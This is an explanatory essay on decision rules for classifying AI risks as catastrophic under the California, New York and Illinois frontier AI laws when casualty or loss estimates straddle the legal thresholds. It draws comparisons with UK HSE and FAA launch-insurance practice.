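# Deciding whether a risk counts as catastrophic when casualty or loss estimates fall on both sides of a legal threshold

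## The legal thresholds and the estimates compared with them

Three American states regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models, and "catastrophic risk" is a central term in all three laws. California enacted the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The laws require large developers to publish plans for dealing with risks above this threshold, but not for risks below it.

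Nobody knows in advance, though, how many people a hypothetical attack would hurt, so an honest estimate is a range. When the range starts below the line and ends above it, as it often does, it is called a straddling estimate. For example, an analyst might expect about 20 casualties from an attack and regard anything between 4 and 100 as plausible. The risk is catastrophic if judged by the upper figure of 100 but not if judged by the expected 20, and the statutes don't settle which figure to use. A decision rule is a method, fixed in advance, for comparing an uncertain estimate with the line. If the rule puts a risk above the line, the risk is covered, meaning that the developer's plan has to assess and mitigate it.

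### The California definition

The full text of the definition is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. It concerns "frontier developers," who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, whose revenue (counting affiliates) passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties.

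The definition opens with a "foreseeable and material risk." These two adjectives are its only words that bear on likelihood, and the act defines neither, so their reach will depend on how courts read them. The risk must be that the developer's work on a model "will materially contribute" to the harm. This wording sets no minimum probability to compare an estimate with, because a risk that something will happen may be a 90% chance or a 1% chance. "Materially contribute" is easier to apply. The model need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. The contribution can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model, so the definition covers a model stolen from the company's servers as well as one released publicly.

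The harm must also reach at least one of two thresholds, each of which is a limb of the definition. The first is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people." On the natural reading, the dead and the seriously injured count together, so an attack that kills 10 people and seriously injures 45 meets the threshold, while one that kills or seriously injures exactly 50 does not. The act does not define serious injury. The second threshold is more than one billion dollars in "damage to, or loss of, property," where property may be tangible or intangible. A separate clause excludes the loss of value of equity. If a cyberattack wipes out a company's data and its share price then collapses, the lost data may count toward the billion, but the fall in the share price does not.

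Under the enacted text, the harm must also arise from a "single incident," so the estimate must be for one incident. Ten separate attacks that injure ten people each do not add up to 100 under this wording. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that the July 2025 version of the bill was broader, covering harm from a single incident, "scheme, or course of conduct." Under that wording, an analyst could have argued for adding up the victims of a whole campaign.

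Last, the incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

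The second item may not cover a criminal who directs a model closely through every stage of a cyberattack, because that direction is a kind of human oversight. The July version, which applied to models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, would have covered that case more easily. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute.

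### New York, Illinois and the move from 100 to 50

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the earlier article with a new one. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word, including the three kinds of conduct and the three exclusions. The bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine on the version sent to the governor, calls it "virtually identical" to the other two.

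| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Casualty limb | more than 50 | more than 50 | more than 50 |
| Property limb | more than $1 billion | more than $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
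| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The casualty threshold was originally higher in both states. California's bill set it at more than 100 people in July 2025 and at more than 50 by the version of September 5. The same committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025), written for the hearing on the later version, lists about a dozen amendments that narrowed the bill to meet opposition, including a higher revenue threshold, no independent audits and a lower maximum penalty. The lower casualty figure is not on the list, presumably because it widens the law, and the analysis gives no reason for the change. New York's original bill used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people, or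 at least $1 billion, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported at the time. The 2026 amendment matched New York's definition to California's.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives New York's threshold as 100 people, the figure from before the text was amended. The error is minor for most purposes, but it matters for an estimate centered on 80 casualties, which is below the old threshold and above the amended one.

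### The duties that turn on the definition

A large frontier developer in California has to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," a document setting out how it manages, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The act lists ten topics for the framework, and the developer can't address several of them without first deciding which risks are catastrophic. It has to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies after making that judgment, and its review before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The developer sets these capability thresholds itself, and they are separate from the legal threshold of 50 people or one billion dollars, which concerns the amount of harm. The developer also has to describe how it uses outside assessors and how it handles catastrophic risk from its internal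 use of its models.

Other duties also depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that fails to follow its own framework also violates the law. New York and Illinois impose much the same duties, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports in New York and California as identical.

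All frontier developers, large or not, must report "critical safety incidents." One of the four kinds is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk," so the duty to report could depend on how the developer had classified the risk. For example, a developer might classify an attack as a catastrophic risk because estimates ran up to 300 casualties. If the attack then injured 12 people, a catastrophic risk would, on a literal reading, have materialized, and the developer would have to report it. If the developer had instead classified the same attack as below the threshold, the case for reporting it as this kind of incident would be weaker.

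California's whistleblower chapter repeats the definition with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model," as Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows. The chapter protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

The definition contains two numbers, 50 and one billion, and both measure harm. It gives no number for probability and does not mention a percentile or an average. It also sets no standard of confidence that an estimate must meet before the developer may treat a risk as above or below the threshold.

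That silence is consistent with the law's design. The Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain what they do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an approach that lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check it. It lists the level of detail in the frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

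It is also unclear who would set a rule for estimates that straddle the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but not to that of catastrophic risk. New York has more room, because the new office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the act. That office is only getting started, and developers could begin registering in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, but its auditors will also have no numerical test to apply to a straddling estimate. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*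 (2026), so there is no federal rule to use instead, and for now the developer makes the first choice of a decision rule.

### How severity estimates work

Severity, written X, is the number of casualties (people killed or seriously injured) from one incident, given that the incident happens. For the property threshold, X is an amount in dollars. Because X can't be known beforehand, an analyst provides a severity distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

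A severity distribution describes how much harm an attack would do if it happened, not how likely the attack is. An attack that experts expect every year can have the same casualty distribution as one they expect once in ten thousand years.

The 95th percentile of the distribution is the number of casualties that the incident has a 95% chance of not exceeding. The 50th percentile is the median, with half the probability on either side of it. The 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, which leaves a 5% chance of a result below the interval and a 5% chance of one above it. The top of the interval is therefore not a worst case, and the interval doesn't show how far casualties could exceed it.

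The mean is the average of all outcomes, weighted by probability, and it can be far from the median. For example, a hypothetical attack might have five equally likely outcomes of 2, 5, 10, 30 and 500 casualties. The median is 10, but the mean is about 109, nearly all of it due to the worst outcome. The median is therefore well below the threshold of 50 and the mean well above it, even though both are calculated from the same undisputed figures.

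Lopsided distributions like this one are common for disasters. Casualties cannot fall below zero but can rise far above the central estimate. Casualty estimates also tend to be products of several uncertain factors. For the release of a toxic agent, an analyst might multiply the number of people in the area by the share who are exposed and the share of those exposed who suffer serious harm. In an example where the central estimate is 20 casualties, each of the three factors could be half or double its central value. The result is 2.5 casualties (20 divided by 8) if all three are low and 160 (20 times 8) if all three are high, so the estimate could fall by only 17.5 but rise by 140.

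When many independent factors multiply in this way, the result tends toward a shape called the lognormal distribution. The name refers to the fact that the logarithm of X follows the familiar symmetric bell curve. X itself has a long tail to the right. In practice this means that the uncertainty is even when expressed as a ratio: if the 95th percentile is five times the median, the 5th percentile is one fifth of it. A single number, σ (sigma), measures the spread, and anyone who has the median and the top of the 90% interval can work it out:

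σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.645

The 1.645 is the distance, in standard deviations, from the center of a bell curve to its 95th percentile. The mean then follows from the median and the spread:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The mean is about 1.6 times the median when σ is 1 and more than seven times the median when σ is 2, so greater uncertainty raises the mean even if the median is unchanged. The lognormal is used for convenience, and casualties from real attacks may follow a distribution with a longer tail. The lognormal also treats casualties as continuous and always above zero, but this matters little when the question is whether they exceed 50.

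### Four scenarios

The four scenarios below are invented to compare decision rules and are not estimates of real attacks. We assume each one meets every other part of the definition, including the requirements for listed conduct and a single incident, so only the number of casualties is in doubt.

| Scenario | Median casualties | 90% interval | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 to 100 | lognormal, σ about 0.98 |
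| B | 20 | 1 to 400 | lognormal, σ about 1.82 |
| C | 80 | 20 to 320 | lognormal, σ about 0.84 |
| D | 0 | 0 to 0 | 3% chance of 10,000; otherwise none |

A and B have the same median and differ only in how much the analyst knows. The 95th percentile is five times the median in A and twenty times the median in B. C has the least uncertainty of the three lognormal scenarios, measured as a ratio. Its median is above the threshold, but its lower end is well under 50. All three estimates straddle the threshold. Under the old threshold of more than 100 people, A would not have done so, because its interval ends at exactly 100, and C's median would have been below the threshold.

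The same scenarios can also illustrate the property threshold. One billion dollars divided by 50 is $20 million, so multiplying every casualty figure by $20 million keeps each scenario in the same position relative to the threshold. Scenario A becomes an attack with a median loss of $400 million and a 90% interval from $80 million to $2 billion.

D has a different shape because it describes an attack that nearly always fails but causes 10,000 casualties when it succeeds. With 97% of the probability on zero casualties, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are all zero, and the 10,000 casualties appear only above the 97th. The whole 90% interval is therefore below the legal threshold, so strictly speaking D does not straddle it. An analyst who reported only the median and that interval would describe the attack as harmless.

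## Rules based on the probability of exceeding the threshold

One way to settle a straddling estimate is to ask how likely the harm is to be above the line. The exceedance probability is the chance that an incident, if it happens, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. (For the property limb, it is the chance of more than one billion dollars of damage.) Under an exceedance rule, the developer covers a risk when this probability is higher than a fixed bar, written p*:

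cover the risk if P(X > T) > p*

Under this kind of rule, a risk counts as catastrophic if its probability of exceeding the statutory threshold meets a set minimum. With a minimum of 25%, a developer would treat an attack with a 30% chance of causing more than 50 casualties as catastrophic, but not one with a 20% chance. Applying the rule requires a probability distribution over severity and a minimum probability, which is a policy choice.

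Testing laboratories face a similar problem when they check a product or a water sample against a legal limit, because every measurement has some error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, recommends choosing a decision rule in advance and shows how to calculate the probability that the true value is within the limit. The same mathematics works for casualty estimates. However, a laboratory can repeat a measurement when the result is unclear, while nobody can measure the casualties of an attack that hasn't happened.

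### Calculating the exceedance probability

For a lognormal distribution, the calculation needs only the median and the spread σ:

P(X > T) = 1 − Φ(ln(T ÷ median) ÷ σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its center. Spreadsheets and statistical tables give its value.

In scenario A, the median is 20 casualties and σ is 0.98. The threshold of 50 is 2.5 times the median, and the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92. Dividing 0.92 by 0.98 puts the threshold 0.94 standard deviations above the median. About 17% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, which is the attack's chance of exceeding the threshold.

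| Scenario | ln(50 ÷ median) | σ | Standard deviations from median to line | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 17% |
| B | 0.92 | 1.82 | 0.50 | 31% |
| C | −0.47 | 0.84 | −0.56 | 71% |
| D | not lognormal | not lognormal | not lognormal | 3% |

In Scenario D, the probability of exceeding the threshold is the 3% chance that the attack succeeds, so there is no need for a formula. For the other three scenarios, starting the count at 51 casualties instead of 50 changes this probability by less than one percentage point.

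A and B have the same median, but B is nearly twice as likely to exceed the threshold because its estimate is less certain. When the median is above the threshold, more uncertainty lowers the probability of exceeding it. If C had the same spread as B, for example, its probability would fall from 71% to 60%. In both cases, a wider spread moves the probability toward 50%.

This gives developers a reason to do more research on risks like B. If new evidence left the median at 20 but narrowed the interval to match A's, the probability would drop from 31% to 17%, and under a 25% bar the developer could stop covering the risk. Developers also have a reason to report a narrower interval than the evidence supports.

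The rule does not depend on how far the harm might exceed the threshold. If the rare outcome in D were 51 casualties instead of 10,000, the probability of exceeding the threshold would still be 3%.

### When an interval is not enough

Analysts often report a median and a 90% interval without naming a distribution, but those three numbers are enough to apply some exceedance rules. In scenario A, the 95th percentile is above the legal threshold and the median is below it, so the probability of exceeding the threshold is between 5% and 50%. A developer with a 5% cutoff can therefore cover the risk, and one with a 50% cutoff can leave it out.

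If the bar is between 5% and 50%, the answer depends on the shape of the distribution. The lognormal gives scenario A a 17% probability of exceeding the threshold. If the analyst instead spread the probability between the median of 20 and the 95th percentile of 100 evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median and the interval would stay the same, but the exceedance probability would be 24%. Under a 20% bar, the developer would cover the risk with the second distribution but not with the first.

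OIML's guide similarly warns that if a measurement's interval extends past a legal limit and the distribution is unknown, no definite conclusion about the probability of exceeding the limit is possible. A developer that uses an intermediate bar therefore has to state both the interval and the distribution it assumed.

### Percentile rules are exceedance rules

A developer could instead pick a percentile of the severity distribution and compare it with the line. A rule that uses the 95th percentile looks quite different from a rule about probabilities, but the two always give the same answer if the bar is 5%. In general:

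the q-th percentile is above T exactly when P(X > T) is greater than 1 − q

Let x be the q-th percentile of a continuous distribution, so that the probability of a result at or below x is q.

1. Suppose x is above T. Some of the probability q then lies between T and x, so the probability of a result at or below T is less than q. The remaining probability, which is the chance of exceeding T, must be greater than 1 − q.
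2. Suppose instead that the chance of exceeding T is greater than 1 − q. The probability of a result at or below T is then less than q. Since the probability of a result at or below x is exactly q, x must be above T.

The first step assumes that the distribution has no gap between T and x, but scenario D has one between 0 and 10,000. The result still holds for D if the percentile means the smallest number of casualties for which the probability of that many or fewer is at least q. The 97th percentile of D is then 0 and the 98th is 10,000, which matches an exceedance probability of 3%.

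The upper-bound rule, which compares the 95th percentile with the threshold, is therefore an exceedance rule with a 5% cutoff, and the median rule is one with a 50% cutoff. Choosing a percentile means deciding how large a chance of catastrophe a developer may leave out of its plan. "We used the median" can sound like a technical choice, but it means the developer leaves out any attack with less than an even chance of exceeding the threshold.

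### Choosing the bar from the costs of error

A developer can mistakenly cover a risk that is below the threshold (a false inclusion) or leave out one that is above it (a missed risk). Let F be the harm from a false inclusion, M the harm from a missed risk and p the exceedance probability. Correct decisions are assumed to cause no harm.

If the developer covers the risk, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it leaves the risk out, it makes a mistake with probability p, and the expected cost is p × M. Covering the risk is cheaper when

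p × M > (1 − p) × F

and rearranging this gives the bar:

p* = F ÷ (F + M)

The required probability depends only on how bad missing a catastrophic risk is relative to a false inclusion. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the required probability is 50%. If missing a risk is 19 times as bad, it is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If missing a risk is 99 times as bad, it is 1%.

| Bar | Equivalent percentile | Cost of a missed risk | Scenarios covered |
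|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50th (median) | M = F | C |
| 25% | 75th | M = 3F | B, C |
| 10% | 90th | M = 9F | A, B, C |
| 5% | 95th | M = 19F | A, B, C |
| 1% | 99th | M = 99F | A, B, C, D |

The formula can also be used to find how many times worse a missed risk must be than a false inclusion for each scenario to be worth covering. This ratio is 0.5 for C, 2.3 for B, 4.7 for A and about 32 for D. People who disagree about the actual ratio can therefore still agree on which scenarios to cover. Someone who puts it at 6 and someone who puts it at 25 would both cover A, B and C and leave out D.

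The costs are harder to estimate. F includes the staff time spent on assessment and the cost of mitigations, which may fall partly on customers if a model starts refusing legitimate requests. M is less than the full harm of a catastrophe, because a safety plan would not have prevented every incident. If covering a risk would halve the expected harm, M is half of that harm. The formula also assigns the same cost to every missed risk, although missing D could mean 10,000 casualties and missing A probably would not. Making the cost grow with severity leads toward rules based on the mean.

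The required probability varies widely between fields, partly because fields differ in how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. In one example in the OIML guide, police issue a speeding ticket only if they are at least 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. If their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, they need a reading of about 107 km/h to ticket a driver in a 100 km/h zone. Requiring 99.9% certainty amounts to treating a wrongful ticket as 999 times as bad as a missed speeder.

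Manufacturing standards can lead to the opposite conclusion. The guide describes a default rule that limits the chance of accepting a defective part to 2.3%. This limit is right if accepting a defective part costs about 42 times as much as rejecting a good one.

Covering a risk under the AI laws is more like rejecting a part than issuing a ticket, because it doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. It requires the developer to assess and mitigate a danger that may turn out to be smaller than feared. This favors setting the required probability of exceeding the threshold well below 50%, but not close to zero, because a developer that covered every remote possibility would have less time for the likely ones.

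### Who sets the costs

Calculation cannot determine how much worse a missed catastrophe is than an unnecessary page in a safety plan. *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014) describes evaluating measurement uncertainty as a technical activity but selecting a decision rule as "a business decision that involves cost considerations." Treating the choice as a business decision often works well enough in manufacturing, because the buyer and the seller can negotiate. The OIML guide describes a common rule, called "shared risk," under which the two sides agree to accept any item whose measured value is within the limit and to share the consequences of mistakes.

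The people whom an AI-assisted attack might injure have no such contract with the developer. The developer pays much of the cost of a false inclusion, while most of the cost of a missed risk falls on others. Suppose covering a certain risk costs $2 million. If the developer counted only one maximum California fine of $1 million as the cost of missing the risk, its bar would be 67%, and it would cover only C among the four scenarios. If it counted the harm to the public that the plan could prevent, and that harm were worth $38 million, the bar would be 5%, and it would also cover A and B.

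That is a good reason for a public body to set the bar, or at least the cost ratio. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could do so by regulation. Until a regulator acts, a developer can publish its bar and the cost ratio behind it, so that outsiders can see how it weighed the two mistakes.

### Combining casualties and property damage

Because meeting either the casualty or the property damage threshold is enough, a developer also has to consider property damage. Suppose the attack in scenario A would also destroy property, with a median loss of $400 million and a 90% interval from $50 million to $3.2 billion. The 95th percentile is eight times the median, so σ is about 1.26. The $1 billion threshold is 0.72 standard deviations above the median, so the chance of exceeding it is 23%.

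The chance of crossing at least one line is

P(either) = P(casualties) + P(property) − P(both)

The two separate probabilities, 17% and 23%, aren't enough to calculate the chance of crossing at least one line, because the chance of crossing both could be anywhere from zero to 17%. If every attack that crossed the casualty line also crossed the property line, the chance of crossing at least one would be 23%. If no attack crossed both, it would be 41%. If the two kinds of harm were independent, the chance of crossing both would be about 4% and the chance of crossing at least one would be 37%.

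Casualties and property loss are probably not independent in most attacks, since a larger explosion or a longer power failure does more harm of both kinds. A correlation between their logarithms can represent this. If the two logarithms together follow a two-dimensional bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, the combined chance is 32%, and even with a correlation of 0.9 it is 26%.

With a 25% bar, scenario A does not meet the bar on either limb alone, but it does when the two are combined, under any of these correlations. The combined test fits the laws better because their definition requires harm above at least one of the thresholds and does not require the developer to know which. Testing each limb separately can exclude a risk whose combined probability is almost twice the bar.

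Percentile rules have the same weakness if the developer applies them to casualties and losses separately. In this example, the 75th percentiles are 39 casualties and about $940 million, both below their thresholds, but the chance of exceeding at least one threshold may well be above 25%.

However, the laws provide no way to combine injuries and property damage to meet a threshold. An attack that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property is below both thresholds.

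### Severity and frequency

To find out how often catastrophic incidents would occur, an analyst needs the frequency of incidents as well as the exceedance probability:

yearly frequency of incidents above the line = yearly frequency of incidents × P(X > T)

When the result is small, it also nearly equals the chance of at least one such incident in a year. If attacks like A happen once every ten years, the chance of one that exceeds the threshold is about 1.7% a year (0.1 × 17%). If attacks like C happen once every thousand years, it is about 0.07% a year (0.001 × 71%). A rule that requires at least a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold covers C and leaves out A, even though A would produce catastrophes about 25 times as often.

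A rule that ignores frequency also depends on what the analyst counts as an incident. Suppose the attack in scenario D, which has a 3% chance of success, is attempted once a year. If every attempt is an incident, the exceedance probability is 3%. If only successful attacks count, there are 0.03 incidents a year and each has an exceedance probability of 100%. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 3% under either definition, but D fails a 5% bar under the first and passes any bar below 100% under the second.

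Developers can keep a rule based on severity alone and define incidents consistently, for instance by counting every serious attempt. Or they can base the rule on the yearly probability of an incident above the threshold, which avoids the problem of defining an incident but requires estimating how often such incidents occur. For new kinds of AI-assisted attack, frequency may be even harder to estimate than severity.

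Frequency also affects the costs of error, because a developer pays to cover a risk whether or not an attack happens, but missing the risk does harm only if one does. Suppose that covering the risk would prevent harm worth 1,000 times F in an attack above the legal threshold. If the chance of an attack during the life of the plan is 10%, the expected harm from missing the risk is 100F and the bar for covering it is about 1%. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is F and the bar is 50%.

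### The British limit for accidents that kill 50 or more

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also uses a threshold of 50 deaths, in a rule that combines severity with frequency. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works next to a housing estate.

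The figure came from ministers' decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE studied the risk there using frequency curves, which plot how often accidents might kill at least a given number of people. Parliament discussed the reports on the site, and after improvements ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. HSE then used that level of risk as its general limit for major industrial sites. Because ministers had already accepted the risk at Canvey Island, no one had to assign a value to a missed risk.

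The British rule is not a direct model for the American AI laws, because it covers events with 50 or more deaths, while they cover events with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. HSE also says its criteria are guidelines to be used with common sense, and warns that this one may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crowd crush. Still, we can easily apply its arithmetic to the four scenarios if we treat every casualty as a death. The table shows how often each attack would have to occur for its catastrophic outcomes to reach one in 5,000 a year.

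| Scenario | Exceedance probability | Attack frequency at which the British limit is reached |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | once in about 870 years |
| B | 31% | once in about 1,540 years |
| C | 71% | once in about 3,560 years |
| D | 3% | once in 150 years |

The last column gives the frequency above which an attack would be intolerable. By this standard, D is a serious concern if anyone attempts it more than once in 150 years, although a median rule and a 95th-percentile rule would both exclude it.

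HSE assesses a site's risk as a whole, so a company cannot stay under the limit by dividing one large danger into many small scenarios. If ten kinds of accident each have a one in 20,000 chance per year of killing 50 people, their combined chance is about one in 2,000 per year, which is above the limit. An AI developer that assessed its attack scenarios one at a time could miss that their combined probability exceeds a limit.

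The AI laws also differ from the British approach in how they treat risks below the line. In Britain, a company whose risk is below the intolerable level usually still has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The AI laws do not require a developer to include such a risk in its framework. Missing a risk is therefore likely to have worse consequences under the AI laws, which is a reason to set a lower probability cutoff.

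The probability that triggers a rule can depend on how much a false alarm would cost, as in HSE's advice on new buildings near chemical plants. HSE advises against most new housing where a person's risk of death would be more than 10 in a million a year. Its general limit for risks imposed on members of the public is ten times as high, at one in 10,000 a year. HSE reasons that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs less than making an existing development safer. The same reasoning might support acting at a lower probability for AI models before their release, when adding a safeguard disrupts fewer customers.

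HSE's since-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* extended the limit to accidents that kill more or fewer than 50 people by making the tolerable frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths. An accident that kills 500 would be intolerable at one in 50,000 a year. The guidance also mentioned a suggestion that companies near the intolerable level should spend up to ten times the value of the expected benefit on safety. If F and M were equal in money terms, giving M ten times the weight would produce a bar of 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

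The 2001 framework remains in use. In June 2025, HSE was moving it to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

### Maximum probable loss in American space launches

The American rules for private rocket launches reverse the calculation used in an exceedance rule. They set a probability and require calculating the loss that corresponds to it, instead of setting an amount of harm and calculating the probability of exceeding it. This loss, called the maximum probable loss, determines how much insurance or other financial cover a launch company must have.

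eCFR's *§ 440.3 Definitions*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, defines it as the greatest loss from injury or property damage "that is reasonably expected to result" from the licensed activity. The regulation then turns "reasonably expected" into numbers. For members of the public and other third parties, it means a loss with a probability of at least one in 10 million. For government property and personnel, it means a probability of at least one in 100,000. The AI laws attach no such numbers to "foreseeable and material risk."

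These probabilities are per launch, counting launches that succeed, rather than per accident. If one launch in 50 failed, a cutoff of one in 10 million per launch would equal one in 200,000 per failed launch. The insured amount would then be the 99.9995th percentile of losses from a failed launch, far above the 95th percentile that an AI developer might use.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, set the bar at one in 10 million so that companies would still need liability insurance, rather than deriving it from the consequences of error. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a report by an advisory group from the aerospace and aviation industries, quotes the agency's 1996 explanation. The FAA believed that a launch from a federal site had at most about a one in a million chance of injuring a member of the public.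 With a bar of one in a million, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and companies would have needed no liability insurance, which the agency thought Congress could not have intended.

The committee objects that the agency chose the number to produce a particular result, and it recommends a bar of one in a million. Its best argument is that the original reason no longer seems to hold, because the FAA told the committee that the higher bar would be unlikely to make the loss figures negligible today.

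The committee's argument from experience is weaker. About 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved member of the public, but that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above roughly three in 1,000 per launch. That is 3,000 times the bar the committee wants, and the committee acknowledges that the number of launches is low for such small probabilities. Its members would also benefit from lower insurance requirements. As of July 2026, the regulation still set the bar at one in 10 million.

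Unlike the AI laws, the FAA combines injuries and property damage in a single dollar figure. In *Financial Responsibility Requirements for Licensed Launch Activities* (1998), the agency valued a life at $3 million for these calculations, and the committee recommends keeping that amount for each casualty. At that value, 50 casualties count as $150 million, much less than the AI laws' $1 billion threshold for property damage. The attack with 40 serious injuries and $900 million of property damage, which is below both thresholds in the AI laws, would count as a loss of $1.02 billion.

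Under eCFR's *§ 440.7 Determination of maximum probable loss*, the FAA determines the figure for each license or permit. Launch companies do not choose the bar or carry out the official calculation, which keeps the decision away from the party that pays for the insurance. In 2015 Congress ordered a review of the method, which had to consider both the government's exposure to costs and the burden on launch companies (FAA, 2021). The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee complains, however, that companies cannot see how the agency gets its numbers, and it asks the FAA to publish its method and the main factors behind each result. Under the AI laws, the developer produces the severity estimate and, for now, also chooses the bar, so outsiders would need to see both to check its decision.

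## Rules based on the upper bound

A developer that worries more about missing a catastrophe than about covering too much can compare the threshold with the upper end of the estimate. It chooses a high percentile in advance, usually the 95th, and covers the risk if that percentile of the severity distribution is above 50 casualties. With the 95th percentile, this upper-bound rule is equivalent to covering any risk that has more than a 5% chance of causing more than 50 casualties.

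The 95th percentile is 100 casualties in scenario A, 400 in B and 320 in C, so the rule covers all three. It covers every estimate whose 90% interval straddles the threshold, because the top of that interval is the 95th percentile. The developer needs only that number and can ignore the shape of the distribution, so the rule is easy to apply and easy for an outsider to check.

The developer needs to know which interval the analyst reported. The top of a 90% interval is the 95th percentile, while the top of a 95% interval is the 97.5th, which can be much higher. For an attack with a median of 8 casualties and the same spread as A, the 90% interval ends at 40 and the 95% interval at 54. A developer that used "the top of the range" would cover the attack or leave it out depending on which interval the analyst reported.

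Under this rule, greater uncertainty also makes a risk more likely to be covered. An attack with a median of 3 casualties and B's spread has a 95th percentile of 60, so the developer covers it. A better-understood attack with a median of 40 and a 95th percentile of 48 is not covered, although it would probably hurt more people. This result is defensible if the aim is to identify potential catastrophes, since the chance of exceeding 50 casualties is about 6% for the first attack and 2% for the second.

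### Rare harms above the percentile

In scenario D, the 95th percentile is zero, so the upper-bound rule excludes an attack with a 3% chance of causing 10,000 casualties. Using the 98th percentile would include D but still exclude an attack with a 1% chance of success. Any percentile below the maximum will exclude attacks whose chance of success is small enough.

A developer could instead average the outcomes above the percentile. The worst 5% of outcomes in D consist of a 3% chance of 10,000 casualties and a 2% chance of none, so their average is 6,000. If a successful attack hurt only 51 people, the average would be about 31 and the developer could leave the risk out. The average therefore reflects how bad the rare outcome is, unlike the percentile alone. But the analyst has to estimate the size of the most extreme outcomes, for which there is usually the least evidence.

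### Three meanings of "upper bound"

"Upper bound" can mean a high percentile of severity, as it does in the upper-bound rule. It can also mean an upper confidence limit on the mean, which shows how high the average might be given limited data. Or it can mean a worst credible case, the most harmful outcome an analyst finds believable, with no probability attached. If a framework uses "the upper bound" without defining it, the term could mean any of these.

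The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses both a confidence limit and a worst credible case in Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. EPA's *Supplemental Guidance to RAGS* (1992) tells the program's risk assessors to use the 95% upper confidence limit on a pollutant's average concentration at a site, because a limited number of samples can't establish the true average. If assessors repeatedly calculated this limit from new random samples, it would equal or exceed the true average 95% of the time. EPA warns them not to confuse this limit with the 95th percentile of the concentrations.

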